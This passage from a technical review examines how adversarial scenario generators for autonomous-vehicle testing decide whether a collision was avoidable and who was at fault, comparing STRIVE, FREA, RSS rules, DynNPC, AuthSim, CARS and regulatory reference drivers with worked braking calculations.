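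These rates may be too high because the search uses the adversary's whole future path. Rempe and colleagues show a case in which the ego vehicle avoids a crash in a roundabout by not entering, even though there is no sign of an attack yet. A real planner would have no reason to stay out. Rempe and colleagues don't report how many escapes depend on information about the future path.

The rates may also be too low because the search can miss escapes. It follows gradients from a path that ends in a crash, so it can get stuck before finding an escape. It is also limited to paths that the traffic model's decoder can generate, and a decoder trained on ordinary driving may not generate emergency manoeuvres well.

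Rempe and colleagues checked the search by running their rule-based planner with many different settings, such as higher or lower top speeds. On average, 29.8% of the settings avoided a collision in scenes where the search had found an escape, compared with 11.8% in the other scenes. Scenes where the search found no escape therefore tend to be harder, but some of them did have a collision-free path. That doesn't prove that the planner could have reacted in time, because a lower top speed may have kept the ego vehicle away from the danger.

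One successful path proves that an escape exists, provided that it respects the delay and the limits of the car, but proving that none exists means ruling out every possible response. This is sometimes easy. In the 4 m cut-in with the 0.6-second delay, even if the ego vehicle could brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate sideways at 8 m/s² at the same time, which is more than its tyres allow, it would reach the other car 0.25 seconds after starting to react, having moved only 25 cm sideways. If the other car is squarely in front, no real manoeuvre can do better, so the collision is unavoidable.

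Reachability analysis applies the same idea to more complicated scenes by calculating the whole area the ego vehicle could reach. Zeng and colleagues describe earlier work that edits traffic to make this area smaller. If even an overestimate of this area contains no free space at some moment, a collision is certain. A search that fails after 200 steps does not prove that a collision was unavoidable.

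### Rewinding the simulation by two seconds

In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) avoid giving the ego vehicle knowledge of the future. After each collision, they rewind the simulation by two seconds, change how the ego vehicle drives and run the scene again. The other vehicles keep the same driving policies rather than replaying their old paths, so they can react to what the ego vehicle does differently.

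The tested planner was a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the traffic ahead. It drove straight through a simulated intersection with two other cars. In the right-turn scenes, an oncoming car turned across its path, and in the crossing scenes, a car came from the side. The other cars were trained with reinforcement learning to follow their routes without crashing. Nishiyama and colleagues compared 50 policies for these cars that drove very differently from one another with 50 that drove similarly. They ran each policy from 300 starting arrangements, which gave 15,000 tests for each set of policies in each type of scene.

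For each collision, they first tried up to 100 combinations of three parameters in the same planner, looking for one that avoided the collision. If none did, they replaced the planner with a separate collision-avoiding policy. At every step, this policy samples 30 random actions and picks the one with the lowest estimated collision risk.

| Scene | Other cars' policies | Collisions | Avoided with new settings | Avoided only by the other policy | Not avoided |
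|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | Similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Right turn | Diverse | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Crossing | Similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Crossing | Diverse | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

With diverse traffic, 80 of the 235 crossing failures (34%) were never avoided, compared with 10% of the right-turn failures. In some of the 80, a car had left its route and driven aggressively at the ego vehicle. The failures that were avoided can also help engineers find the cause. In one case, the car in front stopped in a turn, and the ego vehicle braked but then sped up again and hit it. The planner's field of view ahead was too narrow, and Nishiyama and colleagues say that widening it should have prevented the crash.

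They call the remaining failures unavoidable, but neither method can prove this. A hundred trials may miss the right settings. A better collision-avoiding policy might also have escaped more often, because this one estimates risk rather crudely, by assuming that the ego vehicle will act at random after each action.

The results also depend on the ego vehicle being unusually slow and weak. It could drive no faster than 2 m/s, about 7 km/h, and could neither accelerate nor brake harder than 1 m/s². If it had been driving steadily at top speed, it was 4 m from the crash site after the rewind, and full braking would have stopped it within 2 m. In many of the 80 failures, therefore, another car would probably have hit it even if it had braked, and a car with normal acceleration might have got out of the way.

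A fixed rewind would be a bigger problem at higher speeds. Suppose a car's planner fails to respond to a stationary lorry on a wet motorway, and the car hits it at 30 m/s. Two seconds before impact, the car was 60 m from the lorry, but it needed 92 m to stop when braking at 4.9 m/s². Unless the car could have steered around the lorry, the crash would count as unavoidable, even if the lorry had been in plain view for ten seconds. Rewinding to the moment the threat became observable would avoid this error.

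### A learned region of safe states

Both STRIVE and the rewind method check a collision after it has happened. FREA instead estimates during the attack whether the ego vehicle can still escape. Chen and colleagues define a function $h(s)$ that is −1 when the ego vehicle is more than 0.1 m from every other vehicle and 18 otherwise. They then define the value of a state as

$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\,\max_{t}\; h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s$$

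The maximum gives the worst moment of a drive that begins in state $s$, and the minimum selects the ego policy $\pi$ whose worst moment is least bad. If $V^*(s)$ is zero or less, at least one policy keeps the ego vehicle clear of everyone from then on. All such states form the largest feasible region, which is larger than the region in which the tested planner stays safe, because a different planner might have escaped.

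Nobody can calculate this minimum exactly in realistic traffic, so Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it from 300,000 recorded steps in the CARLA simulator. Two driving programs each supplied 100,000 steps in ordinary traffic, and one of them supplied the other 100,000 while driving against an adversary with no limits on how it attacked.

Training then rewards the adversary for reaching a point ahead of the ego vehicle on its route, but only while the network classifies the ego vehicle's current and next states as inside the feasible region. Otherwise, training favours actions that make an escape possible again.

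The table shows the results in one of two simulated towns, with the same rule-based ego driver. The last column gives the distance between the two vehicles when the ego vehicle first left the feasible region before a crash.

| Adversary | Collision rate | Distance when escape became impossible |
|---|---|---|
| KING | 76.7% | 7.5 m |
| Same reward as FREA, no feasibility limit | 37.5% | 10.6 m |
| Fixed penalty for leaving the feasible region | 11.3% | 9.1 m |
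| FREA | 5.0% | 6.3 m |

A shorter distance means that the ego vehicle could still have escaped for longer. FREA does best on this measure, but the distance comes from the same network that trained its adversary, so the result partly follows from the training. The collision rate doesn't depend on the network, but any gentle adversary would also have a low one. Chen and colleagues found more near misses with FREA than in ordinary traffic, so its adversary isn't harmless. They don't check separately whether the remaining crashes were avoidable.

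The network learns from actions in the recordings, so it may miss an escape that neither driving program tried. It also learns how the other cars behaved in those recordings, so it may predict an escape through a gap that a new adversary would close. Chen and colleagues report that the region changes with the constants used, which they attribute mainly to a lack of data. They chose constants that kept the average value near zero and produced sensible-looking regions, but did not test the network on scenes with a known answer. SaFeR's estimate of whether an escape remains also comes from a neural network, so it needs the same check.

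The definition of $V^*$ doesn't include a reaction delay either. In the 4 m cut-in, an ego vehicle that brakes immediately needs to decelerate at 3.1 m/s² to avoid a collision, so the state is in the feasible region, but a planner that takes 0.6 seconds to respond will still crash.

### Keeping the ego vehicle on its path until the attack begins

Zeng and colleagues include the delay in their definition of avoidability. A scene is avoidable if the ego vehicle can keep its original controls until 0.6 seconds after the attack starts, then stay on the road and avoid contact with other road users, except vehicles that hit it from behind. It must do this within set limits on acceleration and steering.

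Their generator expresses each type of scenario in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on measured quantities over time. In a scenario where the car in front brakes, for example, one condition requires that car to decelerate at more than 3.5 m/s² for a second, so that an ego vehicle that didn't react would hit it. Another requires the responding ego vehicle to stay at least 0.5 m behind once its delay ends. A language model drafts the conditions from a written description, and a program rejects any draft in which the ego vehicle's conditions refer to the attacker before the onset.

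Each condition can move only one of the vehicles. When Zeng and colleagues let the ego vehicle's conditions also move the attacker, the share of valid scenes fell from 71% to 1%. When they solved for both vehicles at once instead of fixing the attack first, the share fell to 66%. The attacker then hit the ego vehicle, which did not react, in 41% of the cut-ins, although the conditions required only an unsafe gap.

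A separate set of checks, which shares no code with the generator, decides which scenes are valid. The threat must be real and have an observable onset, the generated ego vehicle must avoid a collision, and the attacker must stay on the road and clear of other traffic. The original scene must also fail these checks, so that a danger already present does not count as the generator's success. Of 400 attempts at cut-ins and braking lead vehicles, 284 (71%) passed, compared with 57% for a conventional weighted objective tuned for each type of scenario. The generator's own acceptance test is stricter. It accepted 204 scenes, of which 203 also passed the separate checks.

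An escape that passes these checks can still depend on foresight. The ego vehicle cannot react before the onset, but after that it follows a path that the solver computed using the attacker's full future motion. Zeng and colleagues therefore replaced the solver's response with a simple one, in which the ego vehicle keeps its original motion until the delay has passed and then brakes in its lane. This prevented a collision in all 284 valid scenes, and none required a deceleration above 2.0 m/s².

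This is better evidence than STRIVE's search provides, because the ego vehicle gets no warning and needs no clever manoeuvre. However, the attacker's path stays fixed, and 14 of the 284 scenes are valid only because the checks don't count collisions from behind.

The low braking figures also show how mild the attacks are. In the lead-vehicle scenes from nuScenes, half of the valid attacks required no more than 0.5 m/s², which is about what a car loses when the driver lifts off the accelerator. The solver makes the smallest change that creates the required threat, so it tends to produce a barely sufficient one. Zeng and colleagues then demanded harder scenes by requiring the lead vehicle to brake to a stop, so that the ego vehicle would need more than a chosen deceleration to stop behind it. They ran each version on the same 100 cases:

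| Braking demanded | Valid scenes | Median braking needed | Scenes needing at least 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demand | 73 | 0.5 m/s² | 1 |
| More than 2 m/s² | 72 | 1.5 m/s² | 24 |
| More than 3 m/s² | 68 | 1.75 m/s² | 32 |
| More than 4 m/s² | 64 | 2.0 m/s² | 33 |

The number of valid scenes falls because the ego vehicle may brake at no more than 4.5 m/s². As the required braking approaches that limit, fewer attacks are both hard enough and avoidable. The strictest setting produces only nine fewer valid scenes and raises the number that require firm braking from 1 to 33, so it looks like a good choice for most tests.

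The median braking stays well below the demanded value, partly because the two figures measure different things. The demanded value is based on the distance in which the ego vehicle must stop behind the lead vehicle, which is always counted as at least 2 m. The measured braking only has to prevent contact before the five-second clip ends. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 10 m/s, 22 m from a stationary car, with three seconds of the clip left. Braking at 1.8 m/s² prevents contact during the clip, but the ego vehicle is then still moving at 4.6 m/s and almost touching the other car. To stop in time, it needed to brake at 2.3 m/s² from the start. The limit of 2.0 m/s² across the 284 scenes may therefore be slightly too low. Checking the response for a few more seconds, as STRIVE does, would show whether it is.

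Keeping the ego vehicle on its original path also means the generated response includes no cautious driving before the attack. Zeng and colleagues note that this is appropriate for testing, but that a planner trained on these responses learns to react but not to keep its distance beforehand.

### A careful human driver as the reference

Regulators usually compare a system with a competent human driver. This standard differs from asking whether any escape was physically possible, because a fast computer may be able to prevent a collision that a human could not.

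UN Regulation No. 157 includes a model of a careful driver. In a cut-in, this driver notices the other car once it has drifted 0.375 m sideways, takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to about 7.6 m/s². At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the gap shrinks by 5.75 m before the braking starts and by another 3 m before the speeds match. To avoid a collision, the careful driver therefore needs a gap of about 8.8 m when the drift becomes noticeable.

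The regulation also contains a direct rule for the system. It has to avoid a collision with a car that cuts in at a steady, lower speed if the time to collision, measured as that car crosses into the lane, is more than

$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6\ \mathrm{m/s^2}} + 0.35\ \mathrm{s}$$

Multiplying by $v$ turns this into the braking calculation from the cut-in example, with a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.35 seconds. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the limit is 0.77 seconds, or a gap of 3.8 m. If the car in the 4 m cut-in takes three seconds to change lanes and is 4 m ahead as it crosses the line, the system has to avoid it. The careful driver would fail to avoid it, because the other car was only about 6 m ahead when its drift became noticeable and the driver needs 8.8 m.

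Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict". Like the careful driver in Regulation 157, NIEON is sober and attentive, so it performs better than the average person, who sometimes looks away. The main difference is that the regulation's driver reacts after fixed delays, whereas NIEON's response time depends on how the situation develops. It responds quickly to a sudden, unmistakable threat and more slowly to one that emerges gradually from ordinary driving. This is closer to how people react, but it requires data on human responses and a judgement about when the situation first became surprising. Fixed delays are easier for a regulator to apply and for a manufacturer to reproduce.

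In 2022, Waymo published simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. When the simulated driver had to respond to another road user's dangerous move, NIEON, a model of an attentive human driver, avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's own software avoided 75%. So at least one in eight of these crashes was avoidable even though NIEON didn't avoid it. Waymo's software may have reacted faster, or it may have approached more cautiously and so had more room when the conflict began.

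A human reference is suitable for deciding whether a system meets a minimum standard. It is too lenient for finding faults in a planner, because filtering with it would remove any failure that the car could have avoided but a human could not. In the 4 m cut-in, an engineer who used the careful driver as a filter would discard a crash that the planner could have prevented by braking at 3.3 m/s².

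## Fault: whose behaviour caused the collision

A party is at fault if its breach of a stated driving rule led to the collision, so fault depends on which rule the tester picks. The other driver can be at fault even when the crash was avoidable, as in the 10 m cut-in.

Testers filter crashes by fault because generators produce many that the ego vehicle did not cause. *DYNNPC* (Lu, Tian et al., 2024) cites an earlier project whose generator produced 1,109 failures in 240 hours. Researchers diagnosed the failures by hand and blamed other vehicles for all of them.

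### Safe distances and proper responses

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, is a set of formal rules for assigning blame. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* uses a subset of them. For two cars driving in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

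Here $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car, $v_f$ the speed of the front car and $\rho$ the response time. The formula assumes a bad case in which the rear car accelerates at $a$ until it responds and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$, while the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. A similar formula gives a safe sideways distance.

A situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short. Each car then owes a "proper response" in whichever direction became unsafe last:

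- If the gap along the road became unsafe last, the rear car may accelerate at no more than $a$ during the response time. It must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. The front car may brake, but no harder than $b_{\max}$.
- If the sideways distance became unsafe last, both cars must reduce their sideways speed to zero after the response time.

In the cut-in example, the ego vehicle drives at 15 m/s and the other car at 10 m/s. Suppose the ego vehicle stays in its lane, never brakes and hits the other car. The table compares a cautious set of parameters with the set in the stress-testing paper.

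| | Cautious parameters | Stress-testing paper |
|---|---|---|
| Response time $\rho$ | 0.6 s | 0 s |
| Acceleration $a$ | 2 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| Required braking $b_{\min}$ | 4 m/s² | 6.9 m/s² |
| Hardest braking $b_{\max}$ | 8 m/s² | 6.9 m/s² |
| Safe gap | 35.9 m | 9.1 m |
| Distance that became unsafe last | Sideways | Along the road |
| Party at fault | Car that cut in | Ego vehicle |

With the cautious parameters, a gap of 10 m is far below the required 35.9 m, but that alone does not put the ego vehicle at fault. The gap was already too short while the cars were in separate lanes, where it did not matter. The lane change created the danger, so the rule requires both cars to respond sideways. The ego vehicle has nothing to correct because it isn't moving sideways, but the other car breaks the rule by continuing across.

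With the other parameter set, a gap of 10 m is still safe when the car moves over. The gap falls below 9.1 m about 0.2 seconds later, when the ego vehicle has to brake but doesn't. The vehicles move identically in both columns, so an engineer can learn very little from an RSS verdict reported without its parameters.

Under the cautious parameters, the ego vehicle would also be at fault if the car had cut in 40 m ahead. The gap would then become unsafe about 0.8 seconds after the lane change, and the ego vehicle would have to brake.

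### Putting blame into the search

Adaptive stress testing normally rewards any sufficiently likely collision. In one experiment, *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* applied it to two cars approaching a crosswalk with a pedestrian on each side. In all 25 failures it returned, the first car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then came too close to the car.

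A second search also rewarded failures whose paths differed from those it had already found. Pedestrians caused 15 of its 25 failures. In four others, the first car braked too little and came too close to a pedestrian, and in the remaining six, the second car followed the first too closely. This search used no rule about blame, so rewarding variety was enough to find ten failures that the cars caused.

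The separate RSS experiment used one car and one pedestrian. It counted a collision as a success only if the car's response was improper for more than a set share of the time steps. The researchers drew 1,000 action sequences from each trained adversary. With the standard reward, the car behaved properly throughout the most common type of collision. With RSS in the reward, every collision included some improper behaviour by the car, and in most it lasted for more than a quarter of the run.

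The reward favours improper behaviour, so that result is partly built in. The experiment still shows that such failures existed and that the standard search mostly missed them. The printed formula for runs without a qualifying collision lowers the reward as the share of improper steps rises. The accompanying explanation implies the opposite, so the sign is probably a misprint.

In one of these collisions, a pedestrian walked out and the car did not stop. The paper says the car was clearly to blame, but attributes the failure to sensor noise, which the adversary controls. The car as a whole broke the rule, but its planner may have responded sensibly to false measurements. An engineer would have to rerun the scene without the noise to find out whether the planner needs fixing.

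### Restricting what the other cars may do

DynNPC, Lu and colleagues' system, tries to prevent crashes that are not the ego vehicle's fault by restricting how the other cars drive. Each car predicts the ego vehicle's path, lists the manoeuvres it is allowed to make, and chooses one that crosses that path where possible. It then picks a speed that lets it yield, overtake or arrive at the same moment as the ego vehicle. It must obey traffic lights, signal, and be at least 30 m from the ego vehicle when starting a lane change in front of it. A genetic algorithm varies the starting positions, speeds, strategies and weather.

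DynNPC and four other scenario generators tested Apollo 8.0, Baidu's driving system, in 12-hour runs. On a straight road, Apollo was at fault in 80.7% of the failures DynNPC produced, compared with 14.9% to 74.5% for the other four. At a crossroads, the share was 82.1%, compared with 13.5% to 55.9% for the three others that could run there.

These shares are not at-fault collision rates, because Lu and colleagues also count crossing a forbidden line, running a red light and failing to reach the destination. Of the 20 distinct kinds of failure they found, 12 were collisions. They assigned blame using a diagnosis tool based on a language model, a causal analysis tool for collisions, and manual checks, so the shares are only as reliable as that diagnosis.

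Changing the minimum distance had a large effect. The figures below are averages per run over both types of road.

| Minimum distance | All failures | Apollo's fault | Share | Distinct kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 404.8 | 141.9 | 35% | 7.0 |
| 30 m | 137.6 | 116.6 | 81% | 9.5 |
| 40 m | 82.8 | 78.6 | 95% | 5.5 |

Of DynNPC's three settings, 30 m looks like the best. The 40 m setting gives the highest share of useful failures but finds the fewest faults. The 20 m setting finds the most faults, but an engineer has to sort through 263 irrelevant failures, and many of the useful ones repeat each other.

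A fixed distance is still a crude rule because it ignores speed. With a 0.6-second delay, an ego vehicle closing at 5 m/s needs to brake at 0.5 m/s² to avoid a car that cuts in 30 m ahead. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, it needs to brake at 11 m/s², which is more than normal tyres can deliver. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some permitted lane changes left Apollo too little time.

### Who hit whom

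*AuthSim* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) builds on the RSS distances to divide the road ahead of the ego vehicle into three regions. In the danger region, the ego vehicle can't avoid a collision even by braking fully at once, assuming the other car keeps its speed. In the boundary region, the ego vehicle can still avoid a collision by braking fully at once, but not if it first accelerates throughout its response time. In the safety region, it can wait until its response time is over before braking, and the braking it then needs ranges from nearly full at the inner edge to gentle at the outer edge. Reinforcement learning rewards the adversary mainly for spending time in the boundary region.

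With their parameters, the danger region in the cut-in example ends at 3.1 m, the boundary region at 5.5 m and the safety region at 80 m. The adversary therefore has more reason to cut in at 4 m than at 10 m.

Yang and colleagues call a collision valid if the ego vehicle ran into the other car, and invalid if the other car ran into the ego vehicle. In 1,000 simulated drives, AuthSim produced 287 collisions, of which 270 (94.1%) were valid. Four other methods had valid shares between 60.4% and 76.6%.

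This criterion is easy to apply but a poor guide to fault. In 232 of the 270 valid collisions, the other car had changed lanes. On average, the crash came 0.75 seconds after that car touched the lane line. If the ego vehicle takes 0.3 seconds to respond, it has 0.45 seconds to brake, and at AuthSim's limit of 4 m/s² it can slow by only 1.8 m/s. Many of these crashes were probably unavoidable once the cut-in began, and the other driver would often be at fault under RSS with cautious parameters. AuthSim still did better than the rival methods, which averaged 0.49 to 0.63 seconds.

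### What a careful driver would have done

Xiao and colleagues, who developed the CARS generator, compare the planner with a reference driver. After a collision, they keep the adversary's path fixed and replay the scene with the reference driver controlling the ego vehicle's speed. If the replay ends without a collision, they attribute the original crash to the planner.

Their main reference is a driver model from UN Regulation No. 157. It waits 0.75 seconds and then brakes at up to 6 m/s², depending on the risk. They also use a Japanese careful-driver model and a driver model that brakes according to RSS distances. The table shows the share of each generator's collisions that they attribute to the planner. Bezier-CAT is a rule-based generator that steers a car into the ego vehicle's path.

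| Generator | UN model | Japanese model | RSS driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| SAFE-SIM | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |

All three reference drivers avoided the crash in 73.8% of the CARS collisions, and none did in 2.2%. The SAFE-SIM result is less certain because it comes from only about 29 collisions, compared with 408 for CARS.

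Xiao and colleagues call this responsibility, but it measures avoidability against a norm and doesn't require anyone to have broken a rule. In the 10 m cut-in, the UN model avoids the other car with at least 2 m to spare if it starts to respond when the gap is 10 m. CARS would therefore attribute a crash to the planner, even where the car that cut in is at fault under RSS. The RSS column doesn't resolve this conflict, because it shows whether an RSS driver would have avoided the crash, not which party broke the RSS rules.

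The reference drivers can only brake along the ego vehicle's original path. If any of the three avoids the crash, it was avoidable with the adversary's behaviour held fixed, but if all three fail, steering might still have prevented it. At least 88.7% of the crashes were therefore avoidable. At a German roundabout, where cars approach from the side, the share avoidable under the UN model fell to 57.5%.

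This restriction may also explain some of STRIVE's low score. Braking cannot prevent a hit from behind, so an adversary that attacks from there will always score badly with these references. Rempe and colleagues found an escape in more than 80% of STRIVE's collisions, but their search could steer and had information about the adversary's future path. They also tested different planners.

CARS rewards its adversary for approaching and hitting the ego vehicle, and penalises it for taking too long. Xiao and colleagues check responsibility only afterwards, so CARS's high share doesn't come from rewarding blame. The adversaries are mild, with peak acceleration averaging 2.3 m/s², compared with 6.1 m/s² for STRIVE's. Only 7.2% of the attributed collisions required near-emergency braking from the UN model. The planner under test therefore failed mostly in encounters that a careful driver would handle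 without much trouble.

### Fault without a driver

*Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports at-fault collisions as a share of all scenes. Its diffusion-based generator, Nexus-Ω, models the attack as a game in which the ego vehicle tries to drive normally and the adversary tries to disrupt it. The adversary gains from pressuring the ego vehicle only where the ego vehicle is responsible for avoiding a collision. Li and colleagues assign fault using nuPlan's rules, which depend largely on how the vehicles touch, for example whether the ego vehicle's front hit the other car.

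| Ego vehicle | Traffic | At fault | Not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays its recorded path | Recorded | 0.02% | 0.97% |
| Replays its recorded path | Attack | 19.50% | 4.47% |
| Keeps a constant velocity | Recorded | 8.00% | 10.35% |
| Keeps a constant velocity | Attack | 17.25% | 6.34% |

The replayed ego vehicle is at fault in 19.5% of attacked scenes, although it has no planner that could have made a mistake. It repeats a path that a human drove in different traffic, and it can't react. "At fault" here can only mean that a driver who followed this path through this traffic would have been to blame. About 81% of the replay's collisions were ones that a driver in its position had a duty to avoid. This is useful information about the attack, but engineers have to test a planner that can react to learn anything about the planner.

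The constant-velocity driver shows why the at-fault rate without an attack matters. It was at fault in 17.25% of scenes under attack, but it was already at fault in 8% with recorded traffic, so the attack accounts for only about half of the higher rate. Its rate of not-at-fault collisions fell under attack, probably because recorded cars cannot brake when the ego vehicle departs from its recorded speed, while generated cars can adapt to its plan.

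Another weakness of measuring the share of crashes that are the ego vehicle's fault is that it depends on how good the planner is. Suppose a planner crashes in 100 scenes and is at fault in 80. If engineers fix the cause of 60 of those 80, the at-fault share drops from 80% to 50% (20 of 40 crashes). This makes the generator look worse, although neither it nor the scenes have changed. Researchers should compare generators on the same planner and report the number of at-fault crashes per scene as well as the share.

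### Should a planner answer for other drivers' mistakes?

Yang and colleagues argue that when an adversary deliberately hits an ego vehicle that is driving normally, the crash is unrelated to the ego vehicle's behaviour and can't help to improve it. A sufficiently determined driver can hit anyone, so penalising a planner for every such crash may make it too cautious, which is also a fault. Lu and colleagues found that Apollo sometimes stayed behind a slow car until it ran out of time, although it had room to overtake.

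The opposing view is that defensive driving is part of safety, because real drivers do run red lights and cut in too closely. Regulation No. 157 supports this view. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, it requires the system to avoid a car that cuts in with a gap of just over 3.8 m, far less than the RSS safe distance of 35.9 m. Mobileye's own RSS principles include a duty to avoid a crash, regardless of who is at fault, if the driver can do so without causing another.

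A strict blame filter would also hide one of the main benefits of a good planner, which is avoiding crashes that other road users initiate. Waymo's software avoided most of the simulated fatal crashes of this kind, but if testers discarded all such crashes, a planner that avoided none of them would look just as good.

Lu and colleagues take a middle position. They expect a driving system to cope with rule-breakers, but not with cars that appear in unreasonable places or make a collision unavoidable. Their method, DynNPC, is stricter. Its cars always obey traffic lights, so it cannot test how Apollo responds to a driver who runs a red light. But Lu and colleagues still blame Apollo for some crashes that began with another driver's mistake. In one, two cars ahead collided and stopped abruptly, and Apollo ran into them because their outlines overlapped in its perception system and it misjudged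 the distance.

The case for defensive driving is stronger when the goal is to find defects. Engineers need to know whether a better planner would have prevented the crash, which does not depend on whether the other driver was at fault. Fault is more useful for deciding who should pay and which of two equally frequent and severe failures to fix first. Testers should therefore record fault and avoidability separately, and discard a crash because the other driver was at fault only if it was also unavoidable.

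### Rear-end collisions

Blame is hardest to use when another car hits the ego vehicle from behind. Lu and colleagues cite the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model US traffic law, under which the rear driver is generally responsible. Li and colleagues call passive rear-end collisions irrelevant. That is reasonable if the ego vehicle is waiting at a red light, but less reasonable if it brakes hard for a plastic bag.

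Suppose the ego vehicle and a car 12 m behind it are travelling at 15 m/s. The ego vehicle brakes at 7 m/s² for no good reason. The follower responds after one second, also brakes at 7 m/s², and hits the ego vehicle because it needs 3 m more to stop than it has. If the ego vehicle had braked at 3 m/s², the follower would have stopped with about 18 m to spare.

With the cautious parameters, RSS requires a gap of 28 m at these speeds and allows the front car to brake at up to 8 m/s², so it assigns fault to the follower. The AuthSim criterion also finds the ego vehicle not at fault, because the other car hit it. Yang and colleagues describe rear-end collisions as meaningless when the ego vehicle has not braked suddenly, but they count every hit from behind as invalid, whatever the ego vehicle did. The CARS test doesn't help either, because its reference drivers can only add braking to the ego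 vehicle's original speed profile and so can't undo a needless stop.

All three methods would therefore miss a planner that habitually brakes for no reason. This could matter in practice, because most of the California reports that Song and colleagues studied were of rear-end collisions, although that category doesn't show which car hit the other.

A better test reruns the scene with the planner replaced by a reference driver who is free to keep going, and with a follower who reacts instead of replaying a recorded path. If the reference driver has no reason to brake and the collision disappears, the planner's braking contributed to the crash, even if the law would blame the car behind. If the ego vehicle had to stop for a child, or was already stopped at a red light, the collision will usually remain, and the engineer can set it aside.

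## Whether the failures found are real defects or artifacts

Suppose a planner has crashed in a generated scene and an engineer has worked out who was at fault. To conclude that the planner has a defect that matters on the road, the engineer has to accept five further claims:

- A real driver could behave as the adversary did.
- The ego vehicle could have escaped once the threat was observable.
- The simulator reproduced the vehicles, the sensor data and the contact correctly.
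- The crash did not depend on road users that could not react, or that reacted as no driver would.
- The planner fails again when small details of the scene change.

If each of the five claims held independently for 90% of a generator's crashes, all five would hold for only 59%. When one of them is false, the planner may still have a defect, but the crash is poor evidence of it.

### A defect the researchers already knew about

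A sensible first test of any fault-finding method is to run it on a planner with a known fault. The rule-based planner that Rempe and colleagues wrote for STRIVE has one, since it follows the lanes on its map and cannot change lanes. They attacked it, set aside the collisions they found no way to avoid, and grouped the rest by the adversary's position and heading at impact. They then tried many combinations of the planner's settings. In most head-on collisions and most collisions from behind, the planner crashed with every combination.

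If an escape exists but no planner setting helps, the fault probably lies in the planner's design. The head-on collisions are convincing evidence of this, because a driver who meets an oncoming car in their own lane will try to swerve. The collisions from behind are weaker evidence, since few drivers change lanes to dodge a car that is about to hit them. Some of the escapes may also have depended on information about the adversary's future path. STRIVE can therefore expose a real design flaw, but this experiment doesn't show that it can find one nobody suspected.

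### Learned planners against avoidable attacks

In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues reported tests of Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, two planners trained on recorded driving that replanned ten times a second. Each planner drove through 100 generated attacks from each collection and through the original, unaltered versions of the same scenes. Separate checks had found that every attack could be escaped. A run counted as a failure if the planner caused a collision or left the drivable area.

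| Planner and scenes | Failures on seeds | Failures on attacks | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner, nuScenes | 0% | 6% | 5 |
| Flow Planner, nuScenes | 2% | 17% | 15 |
| Diffusion Planner, CommonRoad | 3% | 13% | 10 |
| Flow Planner, CommonRoad | 4% | 18% | 15 |

The increases were calculated from unrounded rates, and all four are statistically significant. Almost all the added failures were collisions with the adversary, which was not involved in any failure on the seeds. The planners also had low failure rates on the seeds, so they probably could cope with the simulator and unfamiliar maps.

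The generator did not search for weaknesses in these planners, so it could not exploit their quirks. On CommonRoad, however, the seeds used Diffusion Planner's plans, and Zeng and colleagues kept only those without a collision. This selection lowers the planner's failure rate on the seeds and probably makes the increase on generated scenarios look larger.

Diffusion Planner's failure rate on nuScenes rose by five points, and about four of those points came from only 15 scenes. The rate rose by 50 points in four turning scenes and by 20 points in eleven crossing scenes, but by only two points in cut-ins.

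These attacks were mild, so Zeng and colleagues also tested the planners on harder versions. In these, the adversary brakes to a standstill, and an ego vehicle that hasn't yet reacted must brake at more than 4 m/s² to stop behind it. The next table compares the two versions of each case.

| Attack | Planner | Failures, default version | Failures, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in, nuScenes (62 cases) | Flow Planner | 9% | 58% |
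| Cut-in, nuScenes (62 cases) | Diffusion Planner | 2% | 15% |
| Braking lead car, nuScenes (64 cases) | Flow Planner | 13% | 42% |
| Braking lead car, nuScenes (64 cases) | Diffusion Planner | 8% | 11% |
| Braking lead car, CommonRoad (82 cases) | Flow Planner | 14% | 57% |
| Braking lead car, CommonRoad (82 cases) | Diffusion Planner | 9% | 28% |

The best evidence of a real defect in any of these studies comes from the nuScenes scenes with a braking lead car. In every case, braking at 4.0 m/s² or less was enough to prevent contact during the five-second clip, and a car can brake that hard even on a wet road. Flow Planner still failed in 42% of these cases.

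The harder cut-in is less plausible as human behaviour, because few drivers move into a gap and then stop dead. But an unlikely scene can still reveal a weakness that also causes failures in common ones. Flow Planner also failed often when the car ahead braked to a stop in its own lane, as drivers do when traffic halts suddenly. An engineer who finds a failure in a strange scene should look for a common scene that triggers the same failure.

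### Road users that cannot react, or react too well

Wang and colleagues tested AdvSim's attacks in open loop. The driving system received one second of sensor data and produced a plan for the next five seconds. They counted collisions within three seconds and within five:

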